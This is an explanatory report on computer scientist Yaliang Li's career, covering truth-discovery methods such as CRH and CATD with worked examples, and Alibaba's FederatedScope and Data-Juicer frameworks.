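# Yaliang Li: from truth discovery to Alibaba's Tongyi Lab

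## Career, employers and collaborators

Yaliang Li is a computer scientist at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and works in Bellevue, near Seattle. Li's early research was on truth discovery, methods that estimate which sources are reliable and which of their conflicting claims are true, without known answers to check against. At Alibaba, Li has helped build open-source software, mainly FederatedScope for training models on data that stay with their owners, Data-Juicer for preparing training data, and AgentScope for building agents. A smaller group of Li's papers is about how models keep or lose their safe behaviour when developers train them further.

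A few terms recur throughout. Data quality is how accurate data is and how useful it is for its purpose. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine. A framework is reusable software that supplies the common parts of a kind of program, so that developers write only the parts specific to their own.

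By early 2025, the entry for Yaliang Li in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, listed 35 journal articles and 131 conference papers. It also listed 106 preprints, though many of these are earlier versions of the same papers.

### Singapore and Buffalo

Li's first papers have little to do with the later work. One from 2008 is on an evolutionary optimisation algorithm, and one from 2010 is on telling epileptic from normal brain recordings. From July 2010 to May 2012, Li was a research engineer at Singapore Management University and worked on extracting information from text. A 2011 paper with Jing Jiang and others, for example, used a statistical sequence-labelling model to pick out the words that describe how two things relate.

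Li then did a doctorate under Jing Gao at the University at Buffalo, from 2012 to 2017, and was one of six doctoral students on Gao's *Conflicts to Harmony* project, funded by the US National Science Foundation. The project started from the premise that majority voting usually fails when sources differ in reliability, because a few good sources can be right when many poor ones are wrong. The group tried its methods on problems including weather forecasts, drug side effects, air quality readings and indoor floor plans.

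Li worked closely with another student, Qi Li, and their shared surname makes them easy to confuse. They shared first authorship of the group's 2014 paper on resolving conflicts in mixed kinds of data and of its longer 2016 journal version. Qi Li's dissertation, *Truth Discovery from Crowdsourced Data*, won the department's award in 2017, and its author later became an assistant professor at Iowa State University.

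Yaliang Li was the first author of *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), which had eight authors at four institutions. One co-author, Wei Fan, worked at Baidu's Big Data Lab in Sunnyvale, California. The first version of the survey appeared in May 2015. In June Li began an internship at Baidu Research, also in Sunnyvale, which lasted until May 2016.

### Medical data at Baidu and Tencent

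Li went back to Baidu Research as a research scientist in January 2017, moved to Tencent America in Palo Alto as a senior researcher in March 2018, and left for Alibaba that November. Fan and another colleague, Nan Du, co-authored medical papers with Li in both the Baidu and the Tencent periods, so changing employers did not interrupt this work. These years added a hard practical case to the Buffalo research, medical question-and-answer websites, where claims are free text, most have no verified answer, and a wrong one can hurt somebody.

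One product of the Baidu work was a system for extracting usable medical knowledge from question-and-answer websites. *Extracting Medical Knowledge from Crowdsourced Question Answering Website* (Li, Liu, Du and colleagues, 2016) uses data from xywy.com, a Chinese site where doctors answer patients' questions. Many of the answers are noisy, irrelevant or wrong. The usual remedy is to train a model on a large sample of answers that experts have labelled right or wrong, but the researchers judged this unrealistic because such sites generate so much new material every day that labelling would be too expensive.

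Their system therefore uses truth discovery. It takes the noisy pairs of questions and answers and jointly produces structured statements of medical knowledge and an estimate of each answering doctor's expertise. The system gives an answer more credit when doctors with high estimated expertise support it, and raises its estimate of a doctor's expertise when that doctor's answers earn credit. They also built an application, Ask A Doctor, on top of the system.

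The system learns expertise from the answers alone, which saves on labels but means that a mistake most doctors on the site share would tend to raise their scores. Catching that kind of error still requires some outside check.

A companion paper, *Reliable Medical Diagnosis from Crowdsourcing*, appeared at the WSDM conference in February 2017. Li was again the first author, with Du, Fan, Qi Li, Gao and others. The paper tries to identify trustworthy diagnoses among those offered by people who are not medical experts.

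By Li's months at Tencent, the question had become more specific. Medical knowledge often holds only under some condition. For example, a drug may suit adults but harm infants, and simply stating that it treats a disease leaves this out. *MedTruth* (2018), with Yang Deng as first author and Li as second, presents a method for recovering the missing conditions from electronic medical records and question-and-answer pairs. The method works in three steps on knowledge triples, each of which states a relation between two things.

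1. The system extracts each mention of a triple f_m from the texts, together with the conditions that accompany it.
2. A truth-discovery method estimates a weight ω_k for every source k, where a higher weight means a more reliable source. It also computes a "truth vector" v*_m for the triple, a list of numbers that represents the condition most likely to be correct.
3. From these the system calculates a confidence score p_(m,n) for each pairing of a triple f_m with a condition c_n. A higher score means that the triple is more relevant under that condition.

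The output is a knowledge graph, a network of such facts, in which each fact is stored with its conditions and a score for each condition. Two doctors rarely phrase a condition in the same words, and a method that only counted identical answers would treat "newborns" and "babies under a month" as competing answers. Representing conditions as numerical vectors allows a method to place similar ones close together. *MedTruth* is also semi-supervised, meaning it combines some labelled examples with a larger amount of unlabelled data, whereas the earlier system used no labels.

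### At Alibaba

Li joined Alibaba in November 2018 and has held a post in Bellevue continuously since. Li first worked at DAMO Academy, the research institute that Alibaba founded in 2017, and later moved within the company to Tongyi Lab, which develops Alibaba's Tongyi models, including Qwen.

Li gives no job title for the Alibaba years; "senior researcher" refers to the Tencent post. Purdue University's page for *Mining Reliable Information from Crowdsourced Data*, another of Gao's projects, lists Li among its alumni as "Senior Engineer, Alibaba". The page was last updated in May 2020, more than six years ago, so it is weak evidence of Li's present position.

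In the first years at Alibaba, Li worked on recommender systems, neural networks for graph data, automated model design, and database software. In the 2020 paper *AdaBERT*, Li and co-first author Daoyuan Chen used an automated search to find small, task-specific versions of the language model BERT. The large software projects came later, including FederatedScope in 2022, and many of the people who built them had already written papers with Li.

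Jing Gao, the first of the three collaborators who matter most in the rest of this report, supervised Li's doctorate. Gao received a doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2011 under Jiawei Han, who co-authored the main Buffalo papers on truth discovery. Gao was an associate professor at Buffalo before joining Purdue University in January 2021, and is now a professor there and a Fellow of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Li and Gao continued to collaborate after Li left Buffalo. In 2024 they and others published *FedBiOT*, a method for fine-tuning a language model across several data owners when none of them holds the full model.

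Bolin Ding, Li's most regular senior co-author at Alibaba, worked with Li before Li joined the company. In August 2018, three months before the move, the two published *An Efficient Two-Layer Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Truth Discovery* with Gao, Qi Li and others. The paper is about finding the likely truth in people's reports without exposing what each person reported. It is impossible to tell from the list of authors whether the acquaintance played a part in Li's move. The partnership began with truth discovery, and the two returned to the subject in 2020 with another paper on privacy.

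Jingren Zhou ranks highest of the three Alibaba colleagues and has been the company's chief scientist since June 2026. Zhou and Li first published a paper together in 2019. Of Li's 20 conference papers from 2024 in dblp, Ding co-authored 11 and Zhou only 3. Zhou's 3 all describe software systems: Data-Juicer, a version of FederatedScope for language models, and a system for training models that can stop computing early. Zhou's name thus appears on the big engineering projects far more than on the day-to-day research.

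### Who led the frameworks

The main framework papers all list Li, Ding and Zhou, in that order, as their last three authors. The names before them change from project to project.

| Paper | Year | Number of authors | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FederatedScope* | 2023 | 9 | Yuexiang Xie |
| *Data-Juicer* | 2024 | 13 | Daoyuan Chen |
| *AgentScope* | 2024 | 14, in a fuller list 19 | Dawei Gao |
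| *Data-Juicer 2.0* | 2025 | 15 | Daoyuan Chen |
| *AgentScope 1.0* | 2025 | 23 | Dawei Gao |

In much of computer science, the first author did most of the hands-on work, and the last authors supervised it or ran the group. The table therefore suggests that Xie, Chen and Dawei Gao each did most of the work on one framework, while Li, Ding and Zhou had the senior roles. The two author lists for *AgentScope* are consistent with this. The longer list adds five names and reorders the middle, moving Chen from fifth place to tenth, but keeps the same first author and last three. The three frameworks also seem to come from one team, since each first author appears on the other two frameworks' papers when the longer *AgentScope* list is used.

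Li is listed just before Ding and Zhou, which would be natural for someone who directly supervised the engineers and researchers and reported to the other two. But this is an inference from a loose custom. Author order is not enough to determine who had the idea for Data-Juicer, who decided on its design, or who secured the staff and money. It is also not enough to distinguish a supervisor who read every draft from an executive who was listed because the department paid for the work.

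Other papers give a little more evidence of Li's role. When Zhou is absent, the order of Li and Ding is not fixed. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for instance, lists Ding second to last and Li last. Li is also last on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), where neither Ding nor Zhou is an author. Li therefore seems to be the senior researcher in charge on smaller projects. In federated learning, the kind of training that FederatedScope supports, Li was first author of the KDD 2022 tutorial *A Practical Introduction to Federated Learning*, followed by Ding and Zhou. The record supports calling Li one of the leaders of these frameworks, but not their creator or sole head.

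A paper Li co-wrote on the branch of FederatedScope for graph data won the best paper award in KDD's applied data science track in 2022. Another, on keeping image generators from producing unsafe pictures, won the best student paper award at the ACM Web Conference in 2025. Li was a senior area chair at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and at ICML, a similar conference, in 2026. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers of submitted papers. Li had previously been an area chair at both conferences.

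### The reorganisation of 2026

On 8 June 2026 Alibaba announced that it was merging its Tongyi large-model unit with the Future Life Lab to form a division called Token Foundry. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, runs it directly. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reported the news in a short item, *阿里巴巴升级大模型组织架构，成立Token Foundry事业部*. Under the same plan, Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist, with the task of setting up an institute for research on the future of AI.

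The change placed Zhou outside the division that now holds the Tongyi models, and it is unclear where Li and Ding's group now belongs. 钛媒体 mentioned neither Li nor Ding. The group could have gone to Token Foundry with the rest of the Tongyi unit, or with Zhou to the new institute, where the focus on frontier research is closer to much of what Li publishes. Li still gives Tongyi Lab as the current employer in a list of work that already includes papers for the autumn 2026 conferences. The laboratory may survive under its old name inside the new structure, or Li may just not have changed the entry.

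## Truth discovery: deciding which sources to believe

The truth discovery methods that Li worked on at Buffalo all take a set of objects, a set of sources, and the value each source claims for each object. They return an estimated true value for each object and a weight for each source, with higher weights for sources that seem more reliable.

An obvious way to settle conflicting claims is to take a majority vote, or an average if the claims are numbers, but this treats every source as equally reliable. In their 2015 survey, Li and colleagues give the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest, where the top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A vote would choose 29,035, the most frequent figure, but they count 29,029, from Wikipedia, as correct.

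One reliable source can outweigh a majority of less reliable ones. Suppose one source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and two others do so 60% of the time. If the首 source says yes and the other two say no, the odds still favour yes by about eight to one, provided that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the three sources err independently. In practice, these accuracies are unknown, and measuring them would require the true answers. Truth discovery methods therefore start by guessing the answers, score the sources against that guess, and then use the scores to improve it.

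### How CRH works

In *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, Qi Li, Yaliang Li and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a method called CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data). Heterogeneous data mix categories, such as a city, with numbers, such as a height. Many earlier methods treated every number as a separate label, so forecasts of 79°F and 70°F counted as equally wrong if the true temperature was 80°F. CRH measures closeness differently for each kind of data and then pools the results, which gives it more evidence about each source.

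The method looks for the truths and weights that minimise one sum:

f = Σ_k w_k · D_k, where D_k = Σ_i Σ_m d_m(v*_im, v_im^(k))

Here v_im^(k) is source k's claim about property m of object i, v*_im is the estimated truth, and d_m is a distance measure suited to that property. D_k is source k's total distance from the estimated truths, and w_k is its weight. Estimates far from a heavily weighted source's claims add a lot to the sum, so the estimated truths move towards those claims.

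The weights need a limit, since otherwise ever more negative weights would push the sum down without end. CRH requires that

Σ_k exp(−w_k) = 1

With the truths held fixed, this problem has an exact solution. Write t_k for exp(−w_k). The task is then to minimise −Σ_k D_k log t_k while the t_k add up to 1, and the minimum occurs when each t_k equals source k's share of the total distance. This gives the weight update:

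w_k = −log(D_k / Σ_j D_j)

A source that accounts for half of the total distance gets a weight of 0.69, and one that accounts for a tenth gets 2.30. If the constraint were instead that the weights themselves add up to 1, the best solution would give one source all the weight and ignore the rest.

The other half of the method holds the weights fixed and updates the truths. For a category, the distance is 0 if the claim matches the truth and 1 if it does not, and the best estimate is the value whose supporters have the largest total weight. For a number, CRH divides the absolute difference by the spread of the claims, and the best estimate is the weighted median, the claim for which smaller claims have less than half of the total weight and larger claims have at most half. Squared differences would give a weighted average instead, which a single extreme claim can shift a long way.

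CRH starts from the ordinary vote and average, then alternates between the two updates until the sum hardly falls. The paper proves that this process converges when the distances are squared and the weights obey the constraint above. The proof does not cover the tested version, which uses the plain weighted vote, the median and a different scaling of the weights, but on the weather data that version's sum fell quickly in the first five rounds and then levelled off.

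### Five people and three databases

The paper illustrates the method with three databases that disagree about where five people live and how tall they are in metres.

| Person | Database 1 | Database 2 | Database 3 | Vote and average | CRH | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | NYC, 1.72 | NYC, 1.70 | NYC, 1.90 | NYC, 1.77 | NYC, 1.72 | NYC, 1.72 |
| Mary | LA, 1.62 | LA, 1.61 | LA, 1.85 | LA, 1.69 | LA, 1.62 | LA, 1.62 |
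| Kate | NYC, 1.74 | NYC, 1.72 | LA, 1.65 | NYC, 1.70 | NYC, 1.74 | NYC, 1.75 |
| Mike | NYC, 1.72 | LA, 1.70 | DC, 1.85 | DC, 1.76 | NYC, 1.72 | NYC, 1.71 |
| Joe | DC, 1.72 | NYC, 1.71 | NYC, 1.85 | NYC, 1.76 | DC, 1.72 | DC, 1.73 |

Database 1 has all five cities right, but at the start it looks like the worst of the three on cities because it differs from the vote on both Mike and Joe, while the other two differ from it only once each. The heights offset this, because Database 3 is off by 10 to 23 centimetres on every person. The source weights then change as follows:

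| Round | Database 1 | Database 2 | Database 3 | Databases 2 and 3 together | Joe's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2729 | 0.2521 | 0.1349 | 0.3870 | NYC |
| 2 | 0.5552 | 0.4539 | 0.0149 | 0.4688 | DC |
| 3 | 0.6734 | 0.4077 | 0.0141 | 0.4218 | DC |

In the first round, Database 1 has just enough weight to settle the three-way tie over Mike's city in favour of New York. That correction raises Database 1's estimated reliability and lowers Database 3's. In the second round, Database 1 outweighs the other two combined, so Joe's city changes to DC, although both of the others list New York.

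These weights do not satisfy the stated constraint: the final values of exp(−w_k) add up to about 2.16, not 1. The reason is that in practice Li and colleagues divide each source's distance by the largest distance instead of by the sum, in order to separate good sources from bad ones more sharply. (Taken literally, this rule gives the worst source a weight of exactly 0, so the printed 0.01 probably reflects some small adjustment in the code.)

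Without this change, the same relative distances would give weights of roughly 1.44, 1.18 and 0.78. Databases 2 and 3 would then still outvote Database 1, and the method would still give New York as Joe's city. Its ability to favour a single good source over a majority therefore comes partly from the scaling, which the researchers chose because it worked, and not only from the optimisation problem they set out to solve.

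### Tests on weather, stocks and flights

For the weather test, the researchers collected a month of forecasts for 20 US cities from three websites. They treated each site's forecasts for three different days as separate sources, which gave nine in all. On weather conditions, which are categorical, CRH did clearly better than its rivals but was still wrong more than a third of the time. It made 218 errors in 580 cases, against 266 for TruthFinder, the next best method, and about 281 for a plain vote. On temperatures, its average normalised error was only about 2% lower than that of the simple mean, the best rival.

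The stock data covered 1,000 stocks and 55 sources in July 2011. Errors on categories fell from 1,719 to 1,657 out of 23,677, a small gain on a task where rival methods already did well. The flight data covered 1,200 flights and 38 sources. For departure and arrival gates, the paper's table and text give conflicting error figures, but the gain over a plain vote was slight on either figure. The gain on flight times was much larger, with an average error about 17% below that of the best rival method.

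The comparison on numerical data somewhat favors CRH because several of the rival methods work only on categories, and the researchers had them treat each number as a separate label. The result supports the paper's point that data types need different treatment, but it is weaker evidence that CRH weighs sources better than the rivals do.

CRH did best on simulated data, where it recovered every category correctly and found most of the truths even when only one of eight sources was reliable. The researchers made those sources by adding random noise to correct records, so bad sources rarely agreed on the same wrong answer, which is the most favourable situation for a method that has to find a reliable minority.

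### Three ways to build the same loop

In the 2015 survey, Li and colleagues sort truth discovery methods into three families. Iterative methods specify the two updates directly. In Investment, for example, each source divides its weight equally among its claims, each claim's score is the total weight it receives, raised to the power 1.2, and the sources then receive credit in proportion to what they contributed. Optimisation methods, including CRH, define a quantity to minimise and derive the updates from it. Probabilistic methods model how the claims might have arisen, for instance as draws from a bell curve centred on the truth, with a narrower curve for a more reliable source.

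The three families differ less than this suggests, because optimisation and probabilistic models are usually also solved by alternating updates. The survey does not rank them. Iterative methods are the easiest to explain, while the other two can easily include prior knowledge, as an extra constraint or as an assumption about how reliable sources tend to be.

### What the method takes for granted

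CRH assumes that every item has exactly one true value. That holds for a person's height, but a book can have several authors, and a living person has no date of death. Values can also be true at different levels of detail. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, in Hawaii and in the United States, but a method that allows only one answer treats these as conflicting. *Modeling Truth Existence in Truth Discovery* (2015), by others in the Buffalo group, addresses questions with no true answer by scoring a source partly on whether it gives no answer when none exists.

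CRH also gives each source a single weight for all its claims. Pooling claims about temperatures and weather conditions will therefore mislead unless a website is about equally accurate on both. The University at Buffalo group acknowledged this in the paper's 2016 journal version and suggested splitting a source's weight by property or by type of object. *FaitCrowd* (2015), with Fenglong Ma as first author and Li as second, does something similar for crowdsourced questions by learning the questions' topics together with each person's reliability on each topic. The drawback of any such split is that each weight is based on fewer claims.

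A source's reliability can also change over time. The journal version adds an incremental form of CRH for data that arrive in batches. It multiplies each source's past distance by a decay rate between 0 and 1 before adding the new distance, so old mistakes gradually count for less. This form makes only one pass through the data. On the weather data, it took 3.8 seconds instead of 13.2, but the error rate on conditions rose from 37.6% to 40%.

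### Sources that make few claims

Most sources in real data make only a few claims. In *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2015) examined Wikipedia edit histories of city populations, where 4,107 contributors made about 50,000 claims and most contributors made only a few. If a source makes only one claim, its measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, which is a poor guide to its reliability. Deleting the small sources wastes data. In this dataset, removing every source with less than 1% as many claims as the largest one discarded a fifth of all claims and left about 12% of the items with none.

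The CATD method treats each source's errors as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so a reliable source has errors with a small variance. If the variances were known, the most precise weighted average would weight each source in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. In practice they have to be estimated, and an estimate from only two claims is very unreliable.

1. It starts from an initial guess at the truths, such as the median claim for each item, and computes each source's average squared error.
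2. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the source's true error variance. The fewer claims the source has made, the wider this interval is.
3. It assumes the worst and takes the upper end of the interval, u_s². The source weight is proportional to 1/u_s².
4. It recomputes the truths with these weights and can repeat the process.

The upper end is the sum of the source's squared errors divided by a number from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how much a sum of squared random errors varies. That number depends only on how many claims the source makes, so nobody has to decide by hand what counts as a small source. The paper gives this example.

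| Source | Claims | Observed variance | Upper end of interval | Weight from observed variance | Weight from upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1229 | 0.4839 | 0.9385 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 3.6871 | 0.0161 | 0.0313 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 3.9498 | 0.4839 | 0.0292 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 118.49 | 0.0161 | 0.0010 |

Sources A and C look equally accurate, but A has been accurate over 200 claims and C over only two. A's new weight is more than 30 times C's. C's new weight is even slightly lower than that of B, which has a long record of being inaccurate.

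One test used answers from an app that let people play along with the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. On 2,103 questions, CATD had an error rate of 4.85%, compared with 8.66% for CRH and 9.80% for a plain vote. On the 44 hardest questions, the error rate was 20% for CATD, 45% for CRH and 52% for a plain vote. On a set of biographical facts from Wikipedia, CRH's average error was slightly larger than that of a plain vote, while CATD's was about 11% smaller. Whether weighting helps can therefore depend on the number of claims behind each weight.

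CATD keeps the other assumptions of CRH and adds the assumption that no source is consistently wrong in one direction. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high would violate this assumption, and so would a person who lies on purpose.

### Copying, and language models with a common origin

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that sources err independently. If several websites copy one wrong figure, their agreement pulls the estimated truth towards it and raises their weights. A mistake shared by most doctors has a similar effect in the medical system. Methods usually start by giving every source an equal vote, which makes the problem worse because a large group of wrong sources has more influence from the first round. Li and colleagues warn about this in the survey and cite a task in which 62% of the correct answers were each produced by only one or two of 18 systems.

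Other researchers had already built methods that detect copying by looking for shared mistakes, since two independent sources seldom make the same unusual error. These methods can miss someone who copies from a good source, because there are few shared mistakes to find. Both CRH and CATD left the problem to future work. The University at Buffalo project page lists Li as a co-author of a later paper on it, *Influence-Aware Truth Discovery* (2016).

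One new use of truth discovery is in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model looks up documents before it answers. Ordinary systems choose documents for relevance and ignore how trustworthy their sources are. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) have the model answer a set of test questions from each source separately. They start with equal weights, take a weighted vote on each question, and score each source by how often it agrees with the result, leaving out questions on which it has nothing relevant. Each source's new weight is N times its score, minus 1, where N is the number of possible answers, so a source that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero. They then repeat the vote with the new weights. The procedure is much like CRH, though it builds on a 2014 paper by a different Li. In tests,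 mostly on sources that the researchers generated with known reliability, the method beat the alternatives when reliability varied.

A second use is to combine the answers of several agents, where the independence assumption fails badly. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, ran CRH and CATD on 13 agents that shared only five underlying language models. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, CRH 55.8% and CATD 49.3%. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own, but CRH's source weights ranked the largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, as the most reliable, though each had an accuracy of only 43% to 49%. Across all the agents, CRH's ranking had a correlation of −0.62 with true accuracy. CATD's correction could do little here because it mainly separates sources with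 many claims from those with few, and these agents answered nearly all the same questions.

The remedy that Berti-Equille tested divides each agent's vote by the number of agents that share its underlying model, so the six Llama agents together count as about one. This raised accuracy to 71.6%. But in random smaller pools where the largest group was also the best, the discount did worse than a majority vote on MMLU 84% of the time. Without known answers, neither of the two statistics tested could reliably distinguish these pools from ones where the discount helps. The agents ran on small open models of up to 14 billion parameters, far behind the best models of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger models.

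Known answers could help a great deal, depending on how they were used. According to the 2015 survey, even a few could improve truth discovery by guiding the weights. In Berti-Equille's tests, fixing up to a fifth of the MMLU answers in advance changed accuracy on the remaining questions by at most 0.1 percentage points. Using just 20 known answers to pick the best agent, and ignoring the others, gave an accuracy of 80.5%.

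## Open-source systems for data and agents

Li helped lead three large systems at Alibaba, starting with FederatedScope and followed by Data-Juicer in 2023 and AgentScope in 2024. Like truth discovery, FederatedScope combines contributions from many sources. Truth discovery weights each source by its estimated reliability, while FederatedScope combines partly trained models and usually weights each by the amount of data used to train it.

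### FederatedScope: training on data that stay with their owners

Several hospitals could often train a better model together than any of them could alone, but privacy rules may stop them from pooling their records. In federated learning, each data holder, or client, keeps its data and sends only changes to the model to a central server. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FederatedScope*, divide a round of training into four steps:

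1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each client returns its update, which consists of new values for the model's parameters or the changes to them.
4. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

The standard way to combine updates is an average weighted by each client's number of examples. Suppose the model has a single parameter. One client has 100 examples and returns the value 2, and another has 300 examples and returns 4. The new value is (100 × 2 + 300 × 4) / 400 = 3.5, where a plain average would give 3. The weights reflect the goal of minimizing the average error over all 400 examples, but they also give a client with many bad examples more influence than one with a few good ones. The basic average has no protection against malicious clients, though FederatedScope includes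 some methods that limit the damage they can do.

Most earlier platforms had developers write the whole procedure as one sequence, from a central point of view. That works well if all the clients are alike. Co-first authors Yuexiang Xie and Zhen Wang and their colleagues instead built FederatedScope around events and handlers. An event is either the arrival of a message or a condition becoming true, and a handler is the code that runs in response. When a client receives a model, its handler trains the model and sends back an update. When the server has all the updates, its handler averages them. Each participant has its own handlers, so a developer can change how one client behaves without rewriting the rest.

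This makes it easier to deal with slow clients. If the server has to wait for every client, one phone with a bad connection delays the whole round. In FederatedScope, the server can also average the updates when enough of them have arrived or when time runs out. In the example above, if the larger client misses the deadline, the server uses only the smaller client's value of 2. The late update can still count in the next round at a reduced weight. If the server halves the late update's weight and the smaller client returns 2 again, the average is (100 × 2 + 150 × 4) / 250 = 3.2. The server drops updates that are too old.

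The drawback is that the model may mostly reflect clients with fast devices, whose data may differ from that of other clients. FederatedScope can partly correct for this by taking response speed into account when it selects clients.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much late updates can hurt. In simplified form, after T rounds,

expected remaining error ≤ (1 − μQη)^T × initial error + remainder

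The error is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, Q is the number of training steps each client takes per round, η is the step size, and μ describes how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If μQη is 0.1, the first term falls to about 12% of its starting size after 20 rounds. The remainder does not shrink with more rounds, and it grows with the square of the longest delay. A smaller step size reduces the remainder but makes the first term shrink more slowly. The proof assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally do not have, so the result is only a rough guide to how they would behave.

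Clients can also differ in their data and learning tasks. If the shared model performs worse on a client's data, that drop can be an event that triggers a switch to a personalised version. Clients can share only part of a model. For example, one laboratory might want to predict whether molecules dissolve and another what type of enzyme they are. Both can train the layers that represent molecular structure together while keeping their final layers and their purposes private.

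Graph data, such as networks of molecules or customers, require more of this flexibility because clients may need to exchange descriptions of individual points in the graph as well as model parameters. *FederatedScope-GNN* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2022), an award-winning KDD paper, presented a package for such data. *FedGraph* (2024), which presents a later library with the same purpose, compares existing tools and lists the package as supporting both graph learning and distributed training. This comparison is some evidence that other researchers noticed the package, but not that they used it.

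Even when data stays local, a model update can reveal something about the examples used to compute it. Xie and colleagues say only that federated learning eases privacy concerns to some degree. FederatedScope lets users add random noise to updates or encrypt them, and it can simulate attacks to test how well these protections work. Noise strong enough to hide individual examples usually makes the model less accurate, so users have to choose the balance between privacy and accuracy themselves.

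### Data-Juicer: preparing what a model learns from

FederatedScope leaves the quality of the clients' data to the clients. Data-Juicer works on the data directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Juicer*, built the first version for the text that goes into language models. Daoyuan Chen, Yilun Huang, Zhijian Ma and Hesen Chen shared first authorship. The system consists of small processing steps, or operators, that users can combine in any order. A web page about asthma, for example, might go through four of them:

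1. A formatter loads the page into a standard record, with separate places for the text, for details such as its date, and for statistics.
2. A mapper edits the text, for instance by removing a header or repairing garbled characters.
3. A filter computes a statistic, such as the number of words or the share of words on a blocklist, and drops the page if the result is outside a chosen range.
4. A deduplicator compares the page with the rest of the dataset and removes exact or near copies.

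The system either cleans a page or discards it. A tracing tool shows what each operator changed or removed, so a developer can see, for example, that a filter for long words is discarding medical pages.

Removing duplicates helps with the copying problem in truth discovery, because a claim that appears on 50 copied pages no longer counts 50 times. But none of these four steps checks whether a claim is true, so a well-written page that gives the wrong dose of an asthma drug would pass all of them.

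A recipe is the full plan for a dataset: its sources, their proportions, and the operators to apply, with their settings. The whole recipe can fit in one configuration file, so another team can repeat it or change a single setting and compare the results.

Training a large model on every recipe would take far too much computing power, so Data-Juicer also offers feedback that requires less. In one example, Chen and colleagues choose the proportions for mixing several datasets by maximising n/N + s, where n/N is the share of all available tokens (words or pieces of words) that the mixture keeps, and s is its average score from an automatic quality classifier. A mixture that keeps 40% of the tokens with an average quality of 0.7 scores 1.1, while one that keeps 80% with a quality of 0.5 scores 1.3. The search would choose the larger, lower-quality mixture, which may or may not be right for the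 model's needs. Developers can check by training a small model on each candidate dataset, testing it, and adjusting the recipe.

The 2023 version had over 50 operators. In tests on one machine, it took an average of 50.6% less processing time than an existing tool, and up to 88.7% less.

### Did the data make better models?

To test the effect of the data, Chen and colleagues trained models with the same LLaMA design and training settings on different datasets. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards. Some were trained on the public datasets RedPajama and the Pile, and others on versions refined with Data-Juicer. The models trained on refined data had higher average scores on 16 tasks from HELM, a collection of language-model tests, at all three points checked, up to 150 billion training tokens.

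Their comparison with models from other groups is less convincing. The Data-Juicer model scored 34.21, against 33.97 for Falcon-1.3B, which had trained on 350 billion tokens. Using less than half as much data is a real saving, but the scores are very close, and the two models differed in more than their data.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 7.45%" also includes the effect of extra training. It matches the rise in the model's score from 34.21 to 36.76 after the researchers trained it on another 4.7 billion tokens of refined instruction data. A fairer comparison is with the same model after 15 billion tokens of unrefined instruction data, which scored 35.04. The refined data improved on that score by 4.9% with about a third as many tokens.

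The researchers also fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers.

| Language | Rival dataset | Rival's examples | Data-Juicer's examples | Rival wins | Data-Juicer wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Alpaca | 52,000 | 40,000 | 16 | 44 | 100 |
| English | Random selection | 40,000 | 40,000 | 19 | 36 | 105 |
| Chinese | Belle | 543,000 | 52,000 | 28 | 33 | 99 |
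| Chinese | Random selection | 52,000 | 52,000 | 19 | 45 | 96 |

The rows with random selections are the most informative because both datasets came from the same collection and were the same size. They suggest that choosing examples carefully helps. The result against Belle could easily be chance, but matching Belle with a tenth of the examples is still useful. Most comparisons were ties, and a language model may rate some styles of answer higher than people would.

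All of these models belong to the LLaMA family and have at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model, or one with a different design, might gain less because noisy text harms it less, or might need facts that a strict filter removed. A recipe that worked here would need another test before anyone could assume it works elsewhere.

### Data-Juicer 2.0

The second version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, extends the system to images, video and audio. *Data-Juicer 2.0*, by co-first authors Daoyuan Chen and Yilun Huang and colleagues (2025), describes about 150 operators, many of which use models. For example, one checks whether a caption matches its picture, and others write new training examples. Another kind of operator sends examples to people for labelling and brings their answers back into the process.

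Operators that use models are slow, so running faster ones first can save time. If a quick length filter removes half of the pages, a slow filter after it has half as much to do. Data-Juicer 2.0 times each operator on a small sample and moves the fast ones forward where this does not change the result. This reordering, combined with merging operators that share work, cut processing time by up to 70%. The system also saves its progress after individual operators, so a job that fails late does not have to restart from the beginning.

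The tests used datasets of 560,000 to 70 billion examples and up to 12,800 processor cores. With 1,280 cores, the system removed duplicates from five terabytes of text in 2.8 hours. Doubling the cores cut the time to between 59% and 67% of the original, compared with 50% for perfect scaling. On small text datasets, extra machines helped little and sometimes slowed the work because they spent so much time communicating. Most users with a few hundred thousand examples can therefore use one machine.

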